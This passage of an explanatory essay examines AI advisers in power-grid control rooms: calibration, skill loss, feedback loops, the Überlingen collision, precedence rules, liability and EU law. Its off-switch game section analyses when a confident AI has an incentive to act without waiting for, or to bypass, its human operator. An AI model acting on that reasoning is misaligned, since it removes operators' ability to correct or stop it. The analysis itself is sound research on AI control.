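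**Stable conditions.** Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume that the AI and its alignment stay fixed, but four and a half years is also long enough for a grid to gain new lines, new solar parks and several versions of the AI. Conditions can change within minutes, too. In the competition that Marot and colleagues ran, some alarms failed because the grid collapsed suddenly after losing a line, before a useful warning was possible. A percentage calculated before the line failed is of little use afterwards.

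A company needs less data if it uses fewer confidence levels. With two levels for the operator ("sure" and "unsure") and three for the AI, 1,476 cases would be enough, or about 16 months' worth. The company could collect more cases in a training simulator, provided the exercises include information that operators have and the AI doesn't.

It would often be better still to ask why operators have doubts. If the misleading percentages in the table come from maintenance crews, the AI could be given the crew schedule and stop proposing those plans, whereas a corrected percentage would only warn the operator about them. Calibration by operator confidence makes most sense for knowledge that is hard to enter into a computer, such as a feeling that today's forecast is too optimistic.

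### When the advice is a sequence of switching actions

Many remedial plans have several steps. The grid assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* can propose a sequence of actions and project its effect on the grid. A single percentage for such a plan is ambiguous because it could refer to each step or to the whole plan. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of working, and the chances are independent, the whole plan works in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of cases. An operator who sees "90%" beside every step may well overestimate the plan's chance of working.

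The operator also needs to know more than the chance of finishing, because if the second step fails, the grid may be in a worse state than before the first. Before each step, the AI should show how likely the rest of the plan is to succeed and which lines would be overloaded if the operator had to stop. It should compute both again after every step, because the operator will have learned something in the meantime. For example, a phone call about a crew at the third substation could make a confident operator doubtful halfway through.

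Calibrating these percentages in the same way would take far more data. With 4 levels of operator confidence at each of three steps and 5 levels of AI confidence at the last, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 320 cells instead of 20, before counting the different states of the grid. At 246 plans per cell, developers would need almost 79,000 plans. To reduce that number, they would have to assume that only the operator's latest confidence matters, or make a similar simplification. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect sequences of decisions to be much harder than single decisions, and describe multicalibration for sequences as an open area of research.

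*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI to limit a person's choices instead of showing them percentages. The AI scores every available action from 0 to 1 and offers only those whose score, after a small random boost, is within *ε* of the best. At *ε* = 0 the person gets essentially one option, and at *ε* = 1 they get all of them. An algorithm tries different values of *ε* and keeps the one with which people do best over the whole sequence of decisions.

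In a test of this approach, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. With the best setting, players scored about 30% higher than players without help, and over 2% higher than the AI alone. Players did not have to decide how far to trust the AI, because the narrowed menu partly determined how much they relied on it.

A grid operator could use a shorter menu too, and a company could tune *ε* in a simulator. But the players couldn't choose an action that the AI had excluded. Under the same restriction, a grid operator would have no safe option if crews were working at all the substations on the menu. The control room could let the operator reopen the full list, but the operator would then have to judge when the AI's ranking is wrong, which Straitouri and colleagues' method avoids.

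## How operators and AI change each other over time

In the four and a half years it could take to calibrate an AI's percentages, both the grid and its operators will change. Operators will learn where the AI's advice tends to fail, and they may forget how to manage without it. If developers retrain the AI on what operators do, the AI will change too. An operator and an AI that are aligned at installation may not be aligned three years later, and a pair that starts out poorly aligned may improve.

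### What an operator has to understand

According to Mussi and colleagues, operators need a mental model of the network, their colleagues' work, the AI and their own habits. In the running example, the operator should know where the power will go if the line fails, that operators in a neighbouring control room may be relying on the same line, and that the AI has no data on maintenance crews. The operator's own habits, such as using the same substation every time this line overloads, are harder to notice. Mussi and colleagues suggest that an AI could point out such patterns by "mirroring" past decisions back to the operator.

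Some of this knowledge, such as how a substation works, lasts for years, and operators can learn it in training. Line loads change by the minute, so the operator needs to see them on the screen. Mussi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between explanation, which gives the reasons for a system's past actions, and transparency, which shows its present state. At 14:20, an AI could correctly explain that it proposed switching at 14:00 because the forecast put the line at 108% of its limit. But if the data feed failed at 14:03, the explanation could lead the operator to trust a plan that no longer works. A note saying "last measurement 14:03, plan not checked since" would be more useful.

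More explanation doesn't always help operators. It had no consistent effect in MAHALO, and Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how transparency affects operators' performance. They prefer tools that let operators explore, for example by asking what would happen if the wind dropped, because operators still have to take a simple explanation on trust.

Retraining the AI can suddenly make an operator's mental model of it wrong. If the old version never proposed splitting a certain substation and the new one does, the operator may mistake a good plan for a fault. Developers could release each version with a list of past cases that it would handle differently, which operators could work through as exercises.

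One of Mussi and colleagues' own proposals would make the AI harder to understand. They want assistants to estimate an operator's stress from physiological data and adapt the information on the screen, and they support research on assistants that "look friendlier without the human explicit perception". An operator who doesn't know why the screen is showing less information can't tell whether there is less to see. If a control room uses this kind of adaptation, it should display a notice on the screen.

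### Faster but less aware

AI advice can weaken a person's understanding of a situation within an hour. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) and *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) appear to describe the same experiment in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The first reports 47 participants and the second 48, mostly chemical engineering students.

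All participants had an alarm list and written procedures on a screen. About half also had an AI that named the likely fault, listed the steps to take and gave exact settings. It combined a probabilistic model of the plant, which forecast ten minutes ahead, with reinforcement-learning programs. When a tank's automatic pressure control failed, for example, the model recommended manually setting the nitrogen flow at 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour, and a learning program narrowed this to 5.6. If the program's value had fallen outside the model's range, the AI would have shown only the range.

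Each participant handled three faults, in scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Fault | First step, without AI | First step, with AI | Last adjustment, without AI | Last adjustment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Cooling control fails, many alarms | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

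Participants with the AI took the first step significantly sooner for the first two faults, and made the last adjustment significantly sooner for the second. When the cooling control failed, the AI did not significantly change either time or overall performance. Abbas and colleagues examined several members of the AI group more closely and found that they deviated more from the AI's suggestions in this scenario and opened more of the written procedures.

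During each scenario, the researchers asked participants about the state of the plant and what would happen next, and those with the AI scored significantly lower. In questionnaires after each scenario, both groups rated their own awareness about equally. If the live questions were a good measure, the participants with the AI understood less without noticing it. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness rose, but their own results show that it fell. The AI also made the work less frustrating, although the overall workload score didn't differ significantly.

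Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through the procedures take longer but learn more about the situation. But within the AI group, people who followed the AI's suggestions more closely tended to do better on the live questions. Attentive people may have been better at both following the suggestions and answering the questions, and a correlation in such a small group can't confirm or rule this out.

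Experienced operators might keep track of the plant's state better than students did, or worse if they have had three years of good advice from an AI.

### The co-learning loop

In *co-learning*, the AI learns from operators while operators learn from the AI. In a control room, it would work like this:

1. The AI proposes a plan.
2. The operator accepts, changes or rejects it, and the system records the choice.
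3. From time to time, developers retrain the AI on these records.
4. The new version makes different proposals to operators whose expectations have also changed.

Operators and AI can change each other for the better. For example, if operators keep rejecting plans that require staff at three substations, the AI can learn to look for simpler ones. Mussi and colleagues hope for improvements that neither side could achieve alone, though they note that few real examples of such systems exist.

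Operators' acceptance of a plan is the easiest measure of success to record, but retraining an AI on it can reinforce the operators' errors. Suppose familiar plans keep the grid secure in 92% of cases and operators accept 95% of them, while unfamiliar plans keep it secure in 98% of cases but operators accept only 60%. An AI trained for acceptance will propose the familiar plans. Of every 1,000 proposals, 80 will then be insecure, compared with 20 if the AI proposed unfamiliar plans. The company will nevertheless see the acceptance rate rise and conclude that the AI is improving. Operators will also stop seeing unfamiliar plans, so they will never learn to judge them.

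Experience won't reliably correct this. A plan that breaks the N-1 rule causes visible trouble only if a component fails while the plan is in force. Usually none does, so the bad plan is recorded as a success.

Operators who accept more of the AI's plans get less practice at finding their own. Suppose that in the first year the AI is wrong in 10% of its proposals and operators catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of proposals are wrong and go through. Three years later, the AI is wrong in only 6%, but operators are out of practice and catch only 20% of the errors. Now 4.8% of proposals are wrong and go through, so the team does worse even though the AI has improved. To do better than in the first year, operators would have to catch more than a third of the AI's errors.

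The training data get worse as well. If operators accept every correct proposal, the share of errors among accepted plans rises from 40 in 940 (4.3%) to 48 in 988 (4.9%), and the next version of the AI learns from those plans.

Developers can weaken the feedback loop between operators and the AI by training on outcomes. They could run every plan through a simulator afterwards, whether or not the operator accepted it, using the measured flows and testing the loss of each element in turn. The simulator won't account for things like a maintenance crew on site, so operators' reasons for rejecting plans would still matter. The AI could also keep showing a few unfamiliar plans, labeled as unfamiliar. If the model stays frozen between versions, as EASA's 2024 guidance requires, the company can compare each new version with the old one on the same past cases before anyone relies on it.

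### A loop between two programs

Li and Song's "Co-Alignment" study, described earlier, simulated a small version of this loop. A simulated person guides an AI across a map of 64 squares, using messages from a short list of directions, numbers and landmarks. In training, obstacles cover 20–30% of the squares.

The simulated person has a table of which message to send in each situation. Each message from the AI or hint from the instructor program has a 10% chance of changing the table. The pair earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 0.05 for each word, so developing a short code that both understand helps their score. When both could adapt, the pair took 53.8 steps on average, compared with 59.7 when only the AI could, and reached the goal more often.

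Some of the other results are weaker than they look. Li and Song report a "mutual adaptation rate" of 90%, compared with 27% for a one-way version, which kept the simulated person's behaviour fixed and so was almost guaranteed a low rate. They also say that the codes the pair developed beat hand-designed ones by 84%, but they give no table of results to support this. They tested 15 variants to find out which parts of the system mattered, and these reached the goal in only 3–16% of attempts, compared with 85.5% for the full system. Li and Song don't explain the gap, so it's hard to say what produced the main result.

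The task also differs from control-room work in the ways that matter most here. It is obvious when the goal has been reached, so a bad decision can't pass for a good one as it can under the N-1 rule. Each attempt lasts at most 80 steps, and the simulation doesn't model how people lose skills they stop using. The study suggests that two programs can learn to communicate better by adapting to each other, but it doesn't test the dangers of the feedback loop between operators and AI.

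### The ironies of automation and of AI

The worry about lost skills is older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Her argument has roughly four premises:

- Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
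- Skills deteriorate without use, and people develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens.
- Operators take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.
- Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.

As automation improves, operators intervene less often, but the interventions are harder and operators are less prepared for them. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

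She was mainly concerned with machines that control a process themselves, whereas a decision-support system leaves the operator in charge, but she also discusses advice. She says that people who follow advice react more slowly than if they could work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking. In the formaldehyde experiment, the students without AI were following written procedures and had little experience to draw on, so the results on speed don't necessarily contradict her claim.

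Operators who work with an AI adviser are most at risk of losing the skill of finding a plan. When the branch at TenneT reached 120%, the operator had to think of two switching plans and then a fallback, for an overload the forecast hadn't shown. Someone who has spent years choosing from an AI's list might find this much harder. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Today's grid operators may similarly be good at judging an AI's plans because they used to make their own.

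Losing a skill does harm when the company's emergency plan relies on the operator to take over and use it. The loss matters less where the AI is very reliable or another fallback exists, because operators may no longer need the skill. They also gain new ones, such as recognising when the AI faces a situation it can't handle.

Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and that AI adds new problems because it takes on cognitive tasks. Her five ironies include the difficulty of understanding AI and adapting to it, and the opacity of its limitations. Her argument could be extended to control rooms, where operators cope with an imperfect tool by learning where it fails. They can only do this if they can recognise and predict its failures. An AI's failures are harder to recognise than a simple controller's, and retraining can change where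 they occur. So operators may become less able to compensate for the AI's errors as it takes on more cognitive tasks.

The two arguments imply different training. Working without the AI helps against the loss of skill that Bainbridge describes, but it doesn't teach operators to recognise bad advice. To learn that, they need practice with an AI that is sometimes wrong.

Neither argument is a measurement. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists "capability erosion" as one of six recurring risks of working with AI, but it reviews other literature and adds no data. The experiments on confidence described earlier come closer, since they found that working with an AI can change people's confidence, for better or worse, even after the AI is gone. But they tracked how well people judge themselves rather than their ability to rescue a grid.

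A company could measure how well operators work without the AI by testing them before installation and every year afterwards, and comparing their results with those from a control room that hasn't installed it. One reason for the comparison is that repeated tests give operators practice, which can raise their scores.

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* and received 15 responses. The respondents said that a more volatile power system requires more active balancing work, and they saw automation as essential. They also had concerns about reliability, stress and skill requirements, and past experience with outdated systems and too many tools made them hesitant. This suggests that operators judge a new tool partly by their experience with existing ones. Fifteen responses are too few to represent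 the profession, and the concern about skill requirements may be about learning new skills as much as losing old ones.

### Keeping operators in practice

Mussi and colleagues propose making the operator a *director*, who instructs one or more AI agents, which divide up the detailed work. A director might tell the agents to reduce the load in one region by 20%, and the agents would work out which generators to use and how to reroute the power. Mussi and colleagues argue that this keeps people engaged, whereas passive supervisors lose vigilance and eventually skill. They don't report an experiment that tests this.

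Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos have designed something similar for TenneT, after operators talked them through their reasoning in the control room. The operator's part depends on how much time there is:

- **In real time**, after an unexpected outage, the operator limits the AI's search to one region and a few minutes, then picks a plan.
- **Within the day**, the operator fixes the configuration of one substation, asks the AI to find the best second step, and repeats this until the plan is robust.
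- **A day ahead**, the operator picks two conflicting forecasts, asks for plans for each, and has the AI test each plan against the other forecast.

This keeps the operator thinking about goals and trade-offs, which is more than GridOptions requires today, but it mostly exercises the skill of directing a search. It also takes time. In the running example, a new search and a six-minute check would use up most of the ten minutes left to order redispatch, so the operator could direct the AI only once. Using several agents can add to the operator's workload. Ahmed and colleagues warn that people who oversee them may face too many plausible options, and that one agent's errors can spread to the others.

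An operator who directs an AI's search also needs to learn from bad directions. If the operator limits the search to one region and the best plan is outside it, the mistake may never be noticed. After the emergency, the AI could run the search again without the limit and show the operator how much the limit worsened the plan.

A second remedy is to have operators reason before they see the advice. Mussi and colleagues suggest that an AI could prompt operators to form hypotheses and then provide evidence for or against them. However, this approach duplicates work. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer. People who commit to a view first may also be too sceptical of advice that contradicts it. This remedy therefore suits the evening review of the next day's grid better than an overload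 expected in 40 minutes.

Having operators sometimes make their own plan before seeing the AI's also produces a record of what they would do without it. Suppose a control room receives three serious proposals a day from the AI and five operators share them equally, so each handles about 219 a year. If they accept 95%, each operator works out only about 11 plans a year alone. Making their own plan first in one case out of ten would add about 22 per operator, or about 110 a year for the whole room. Developers could use these plans as training data that the AI's advice hasn't influenced. The company could also test them in a simulator, and a fall from 90% to 80% in the share that work would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

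The third remedy is to practise without AI. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that is unrealistic, training in a simulator. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use the AI when time is short and the traditional procedures when it isn't. This is easy to implement, but operators would then practise mainly on slow problems and depend on the AI for fast ones. In Mietkiewicz and colleagues' experiment, the AI gave no significant advantage in the most demanding scenario, so operators can't rely on it there.

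Simulator practice should therefore focus on fast problems. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. Instructors should switch the AI off halfway through some sessions and include wrong advice in others. Bainbridge warns against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators will stop trusting it. In training, instructors can avoid much of this loss of trust by saying in advance that some of the advice will be wrong, without saying which.

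## Who decides when operator and AI disagree

On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Less than a minute earlier, an air traffic controller had told the passenger crew to descend, and seconds later their aircraft's collision-avoidance system advised them to climb. The passenger crew followed the controller and descended. The cargo crew also descended, as their own system had advised.

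The system, called TCAS, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that at high altitude TCAS issues a traffic alert about 48 seconds before that point and, at about 35 seconds, advises the crew to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

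Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders and radar. These are the main events in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic alert. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew of the passenger jet, a Tupolev, to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew starts to descend. TCAS advises them to climb, and the cargo jet, a Boeing, to descend. |
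| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advice to climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

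The controller never knew that TCAS had contradicted him. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw a warning on their own screens and called three times, but couldn't get through because the telephones weren't working. He needed to give his instruction by 21:33:49, a minute earlier than he did, to keep the aircraft properly separated.

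The rules were unclear about whether the crew should follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to TCAS advice, but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow TCAS. The FAA notes that much the same conflict had occurred over Japan 17 months earlier, when a Boeing 747 followed a controller and a DC-10 followed TCAS. They avoided a collision only through abrupt manoeuvres, which seriously injured nine people.

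Both aircraft at Überlingen had been flying at 36,000 feet. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the Boeing had stayed level and waited for the controller, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Either rule would probably have prevented this collision if everyone had followed it, but deferring to the controller works only when the controller has noticed the danger. TCAS also has better data, since a controller's radar is slower to update and less accurate, according to FlightGlobal.

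The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, strengthened its procedures in rules that applied from November 2003. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes its copy of the European version, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which requires pilots to follow the collision avoidance system's advice even against a controller's instruction, unless that would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre.

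A rule doesn't guarantee that people follow it. Learmount describes a similar incident in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 ignored its system's advice to descend and climbed, as the controller had instructed. An Airbus also climbed, on its own system's advice, and the two aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically.

TCAS applies fixed logic to a narrow problem, and engineers can examine that logic in advance, so its record doesn't justify giving a learning system the same precedence. But the accident does show that unclear precedence is dangerous, because people who each act reasonably can make things worse together. It also shows that final authority is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is a disagreement. The BFU recommended sending TCAS advice to controllers' screens as well.

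### The argument for human final authority

Most proposals for AI in control rooms give the operator the last word. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Operators know facts about the situation that the AI lacks.
2. Operators can catch the AI's errors.
3. Society can hold a person responsible for a decision, but not an AI.

The first premise is often true. In the running example, the operator may know that a crew is working in the substation where the AI proposes to switch. But the AI may also have information the operator lacks, as TCAS did at Überlingen. The premise is therefore a stronger reason to give the operator a way to supply missing facts than to let the operator win every disagreement.

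The second premise depends on how much time the operator has and whether the advice can be checked. An operator with ten minutes and a simulator can test a switching plan, but nobody can check in a few seconds whether a learning program has correctly weighed thousands of configurations. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* also lists limited information and bias from how a system presents its output among the reasons a person nominally in charge may not be in control.

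The operator may also be less accurate than the AI overall, but who should decide depends on who is right when they disagree. Suppose they disagree 100 times. In 20 of those cases, the operator knows a relevant fact that the AI lacks, and is right in 19. In the other 80, they have the same facts, and the operator is right in 24.

| Who wins the disagreement | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
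| Always the operator | 43 |
| Always the AI | 57 |
| The operator if they can name a missing fact, otherwise the AI | 75 |

The last rule does much better than the other two, although real operators can't always put what they know into words. A control room could therefore also let operators reject a plan as unsafe without giving a reason, and review those rejections afterwards. The severity of mistakes matters too, since one of those 20 cases can outweigh dozens of unnecessary redispatch orders if it puts a crew's lives at risk.

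The third premise is true, but it doesn't follow that the person who presses the button should be the one responsible, because the managers who bought the AI, the engineers who tested it and the regulator who approved it are also people.

### Forty minutes and forty seconds

At 14:00 in the running example, the line will overload in 40 minutes. The AI recommends switching at the nearby substation, and the operator prefers redispatch. In a faster version, another line fails without warning at 14:39:20, and protective equipment will disconnect the overloaded line 40 seconds later. Switching and redispatch would both take too long. The only option left is a remote command that cuts the output of a nearby wind farm within ten seconds, so the decision must be made by 14:39:50.

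Letting the operator decide works well when there are 40 minutes to act. The operator can phone the substation, run the six-minute check and still order redispatch by 14:10. With 40 seconds, the operator has half a minute to notice the alarm, read the proposal and judge whether the sensor is faulty. If nothing happens without approval and the operator is on the phone, the line is lost.

**The AI takes precedence in set conditions.** Giving the AI precedence at 14:00 would gain little and could send power through equipment that people are working on. The case for it is much stronger at 14:39:20. Suppose cutting the wind farm costs €2,000 and losing the line costs €200,000 on average. Cutting is then worthwhile if the chance of a real overload is above 1%, so an operator who only suspects a faulty sensor has no good reason to stop the cut.

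The AI should be allowed to act only on a measured overload, and only with actions that people have approved in advance because they do little harm if the alarm is false. As with TCAS, operators shouldn't issue an opposite command until the danger has passed. They would then decide when to restore the wind farm.

**Either side can veto.** An AI veto could be useful at 14:00 if the simulator shows that the operator's plan would overload a second line. Giving both sides a veto generally stops more bad plans, but also more good ones. If operator and AI each wrongly approve 20% of bad plans and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent, only 4% of bad plans get through, but 19% of good plans are rejected. The two can also block each other's plans. The operator might veto switching while the AI vetoes redispatch as too expensive, until it is too late for both, and with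 40 seconds left even one veto means losing the line.

**The company could set a default action in advance**, to take effect if the operator and the AI still disagree at the deadline. In the slower version, redispatch would start at 14:10, and in the faster one the wind farm's output would fall at 14:39:50 unless the operator cancelled it. This removes the stalemate but favours whichever side prefers the default, since that side only has to delay. It is also harder to find a good default for aircraft and power grids, which can't stop the way a train usually can.

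These arrangements can be combined. The operator would decide when there is time to check, with redispatch as the default, and the AI would overrule the operator on a short list of emergency actions. The screen would have to show which rule applies, because a disagreement over who is in charge could use up the 40 seconds.

### Why an AI might accept being overruled

An AI that can act on its own could also ignore the operator. In the assistance games described earlier, the AI tries to serve a person's goals without being sure what those goals are. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use a simple game of this kind to study when the AI would let a person switch it off.

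The AI can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to approve it or switch the AI off. The plan is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The AI doesn't know *U*, but a rational person who knows it will approve the plan only if *U* is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth the average of *max(U, 0)*, which is never less than the value of acting immediately or switching off.

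Suppose the AI estimates an 80% chance that its switching plan is safe, with a value of 10 units, and a 20% chance that it would endanger a crew, with a value of −30 units.

| AI's choice | If the plan is safe | If it endangers a crew | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for an operator who is always right | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for an operator who errs 30% of the time | 7 | −9 | 3.8 |
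| Wait for an operator who errs 50% of the time | 5 | −15 | 1 |

The AI gains 6 units by deferring to a perfect operator instead of acting alone, because being overruled shows that the plan was bad. If the operator rejects good plans and approves bad ones with the same probability *e*, deferring is worth 8 − 14*e* units and acting alone is worth 2, so deferring is better as long as *e* is below about 43%.

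That is a wide margin, but it shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. If the AI is 98% sure that the plan is safe, it has reason to wait only if the operator errs less than about 6% of the time. If it is completely sure, any chance that the operator will mistakenly reject the plan gives it reason to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

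They derive a general formula for an AI whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*:

*incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C*

Here *S* measures how much more likely the person is to approve a plan as its true value rises, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The AI has more reason to defer when it is uncertain, and less when the person's choices have little to do with the plan's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

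Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more deferential but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. This is discouraging for grids, where that number is enormous.

The game also assumes that the AI loses nothing by waiting. With 40 seconds left, the operator may not answer in time. If a perfect operator answers in time with probability *r*, and the plan lapses otherwise, the expected value of waiting is 8*r*. The AI in the example should then act on its own if *r* is below 25%.

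*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops another assumption, that the person knows everything the AI knows. In its example, an AI has file-deletion code that suits either an old or a new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the AI knows which version the code suits.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
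|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to approve on the new version and refuse on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the AI instead runs old-version code without asking and waits only with new-version code, the average rises to 1.75, so even a perfectly rational user is better off if the AI sometimes doesn't ask.

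Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the person can safely have the final say. If the person can tell the AI everything, the AI can have it instead. The AI has time to show the operator its forecast and simulation in the 40-minute version of the running example, but not in the 40-second version. Partial communication may not help, though, because in some of the paper's games, giving the person more information made the best AI policy defer less often.

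The off-switch game gives a reason for a well-designed AI to defer to operators, but it's a poor substitute for a rule. An AI that concludes, rightly or wrongly, that operators often make mistakes has a reason to bypass them. A company can avoid relying on the AI's estimate of operator error by giving it no means of switching equipment except for the approved emergency actions.

### Meaningful human control

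An operator who has no time to think doesn't control a plan just by approving it. The idea of *meaningful human control* came from debates on autonomous weapons, where critics made the same complaint about people who formally approve a machine's attacks. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed a philosophical account of the idea with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

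*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour. To apply this test to the running example, we can add a crew to the substation. If the AI still proposes switching there and the operator has no time to stop it, the control room as a whole fails. If the operator reliably hears about crews and can block the plan, the control room passes, even though the AI alone would fail.

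*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. This can fail even when everyone is competent at their own job, because the developers may not know how grid operators work and the operators may not know where the program fails.

Together, the conditions demand more than a "human in the loop", but they don't require a person to approve every action. A TCAS-style rule can satisfy them if people who understand the system decide in advance when the rule should take precedence, and keep reviewing that decision. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) similarly treats control as a property of the whole organisation, including how it sets boundaries, trains people and reviews what happened.

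The account doesn't say whose reasons the system should track. An AI that recommends waiting because a tired operator wants to wait is tracking the operator's wishes, not the purposes of the job. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that if the relevant reasons apply to everyone, as preventing harm does, tracking them can't identify who is responsible. Tracing has to do that, so before anything goes wrong, a control room needs to name the people who answer for each part of the system.

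### Who takes the blame

If nobody has settled who decides when the operator and the AI disagree, blame may fall on the operator simply because the operator was there. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied high-profile accidents and their media coverage, and introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone, in EPIC's summary, protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

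Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems look safe without saying what the person can actually do. They cite the public policy scholar Ben Green's view that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Law can encourage this. An EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a reason to say a person was involved.

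The official response to Überlingen shows that the person nearest an accident doesn't have to take all the blame. The BFU listed the controller's late instruction among the immediate causes, but it also named the unclear rules and the management that had tolerated one-person night shifts for years. A less thorough investigation might have blamed only the controller. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Swiss air traffic company received the most criticism and accepted that its controller training and safety management had been deficient.

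*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome, a principle that also suits control rooms. If someone's responsibility exceeds their control, the company should either give them more control or move the responsibility to whoever has it. The TCAS rule moves the responsibility by releasing the controller from responsibility for separation during the manoeuvre. The pilot remains partly responsible, because CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision.

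In the 40-minute case, an operator who skipped an available check could fairly be asked why. In the 40-second case, the people who put a bad automatic action on the approved list should be responsible for it. The control room's log should record when the proposal appeared, what the screen showed and which options were still open, so that reviewers can tell such cases apart later.

### What the law requires in December 2026

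Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

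These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

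It is also unclear what the duties will mean in practice. A tool that suggests tomorrow's switching plans may not count as a safety component. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Wilson and colleagues say the legal meaning of effective oversight is still unsettled. Article 14's requirements depend on what is proportionate, so it probably allows an automatic emergency action if operators can disable it beforehand and reverse it afterwards. An AI that switched at 14:00 over an operator's objection would be much harder to defend.

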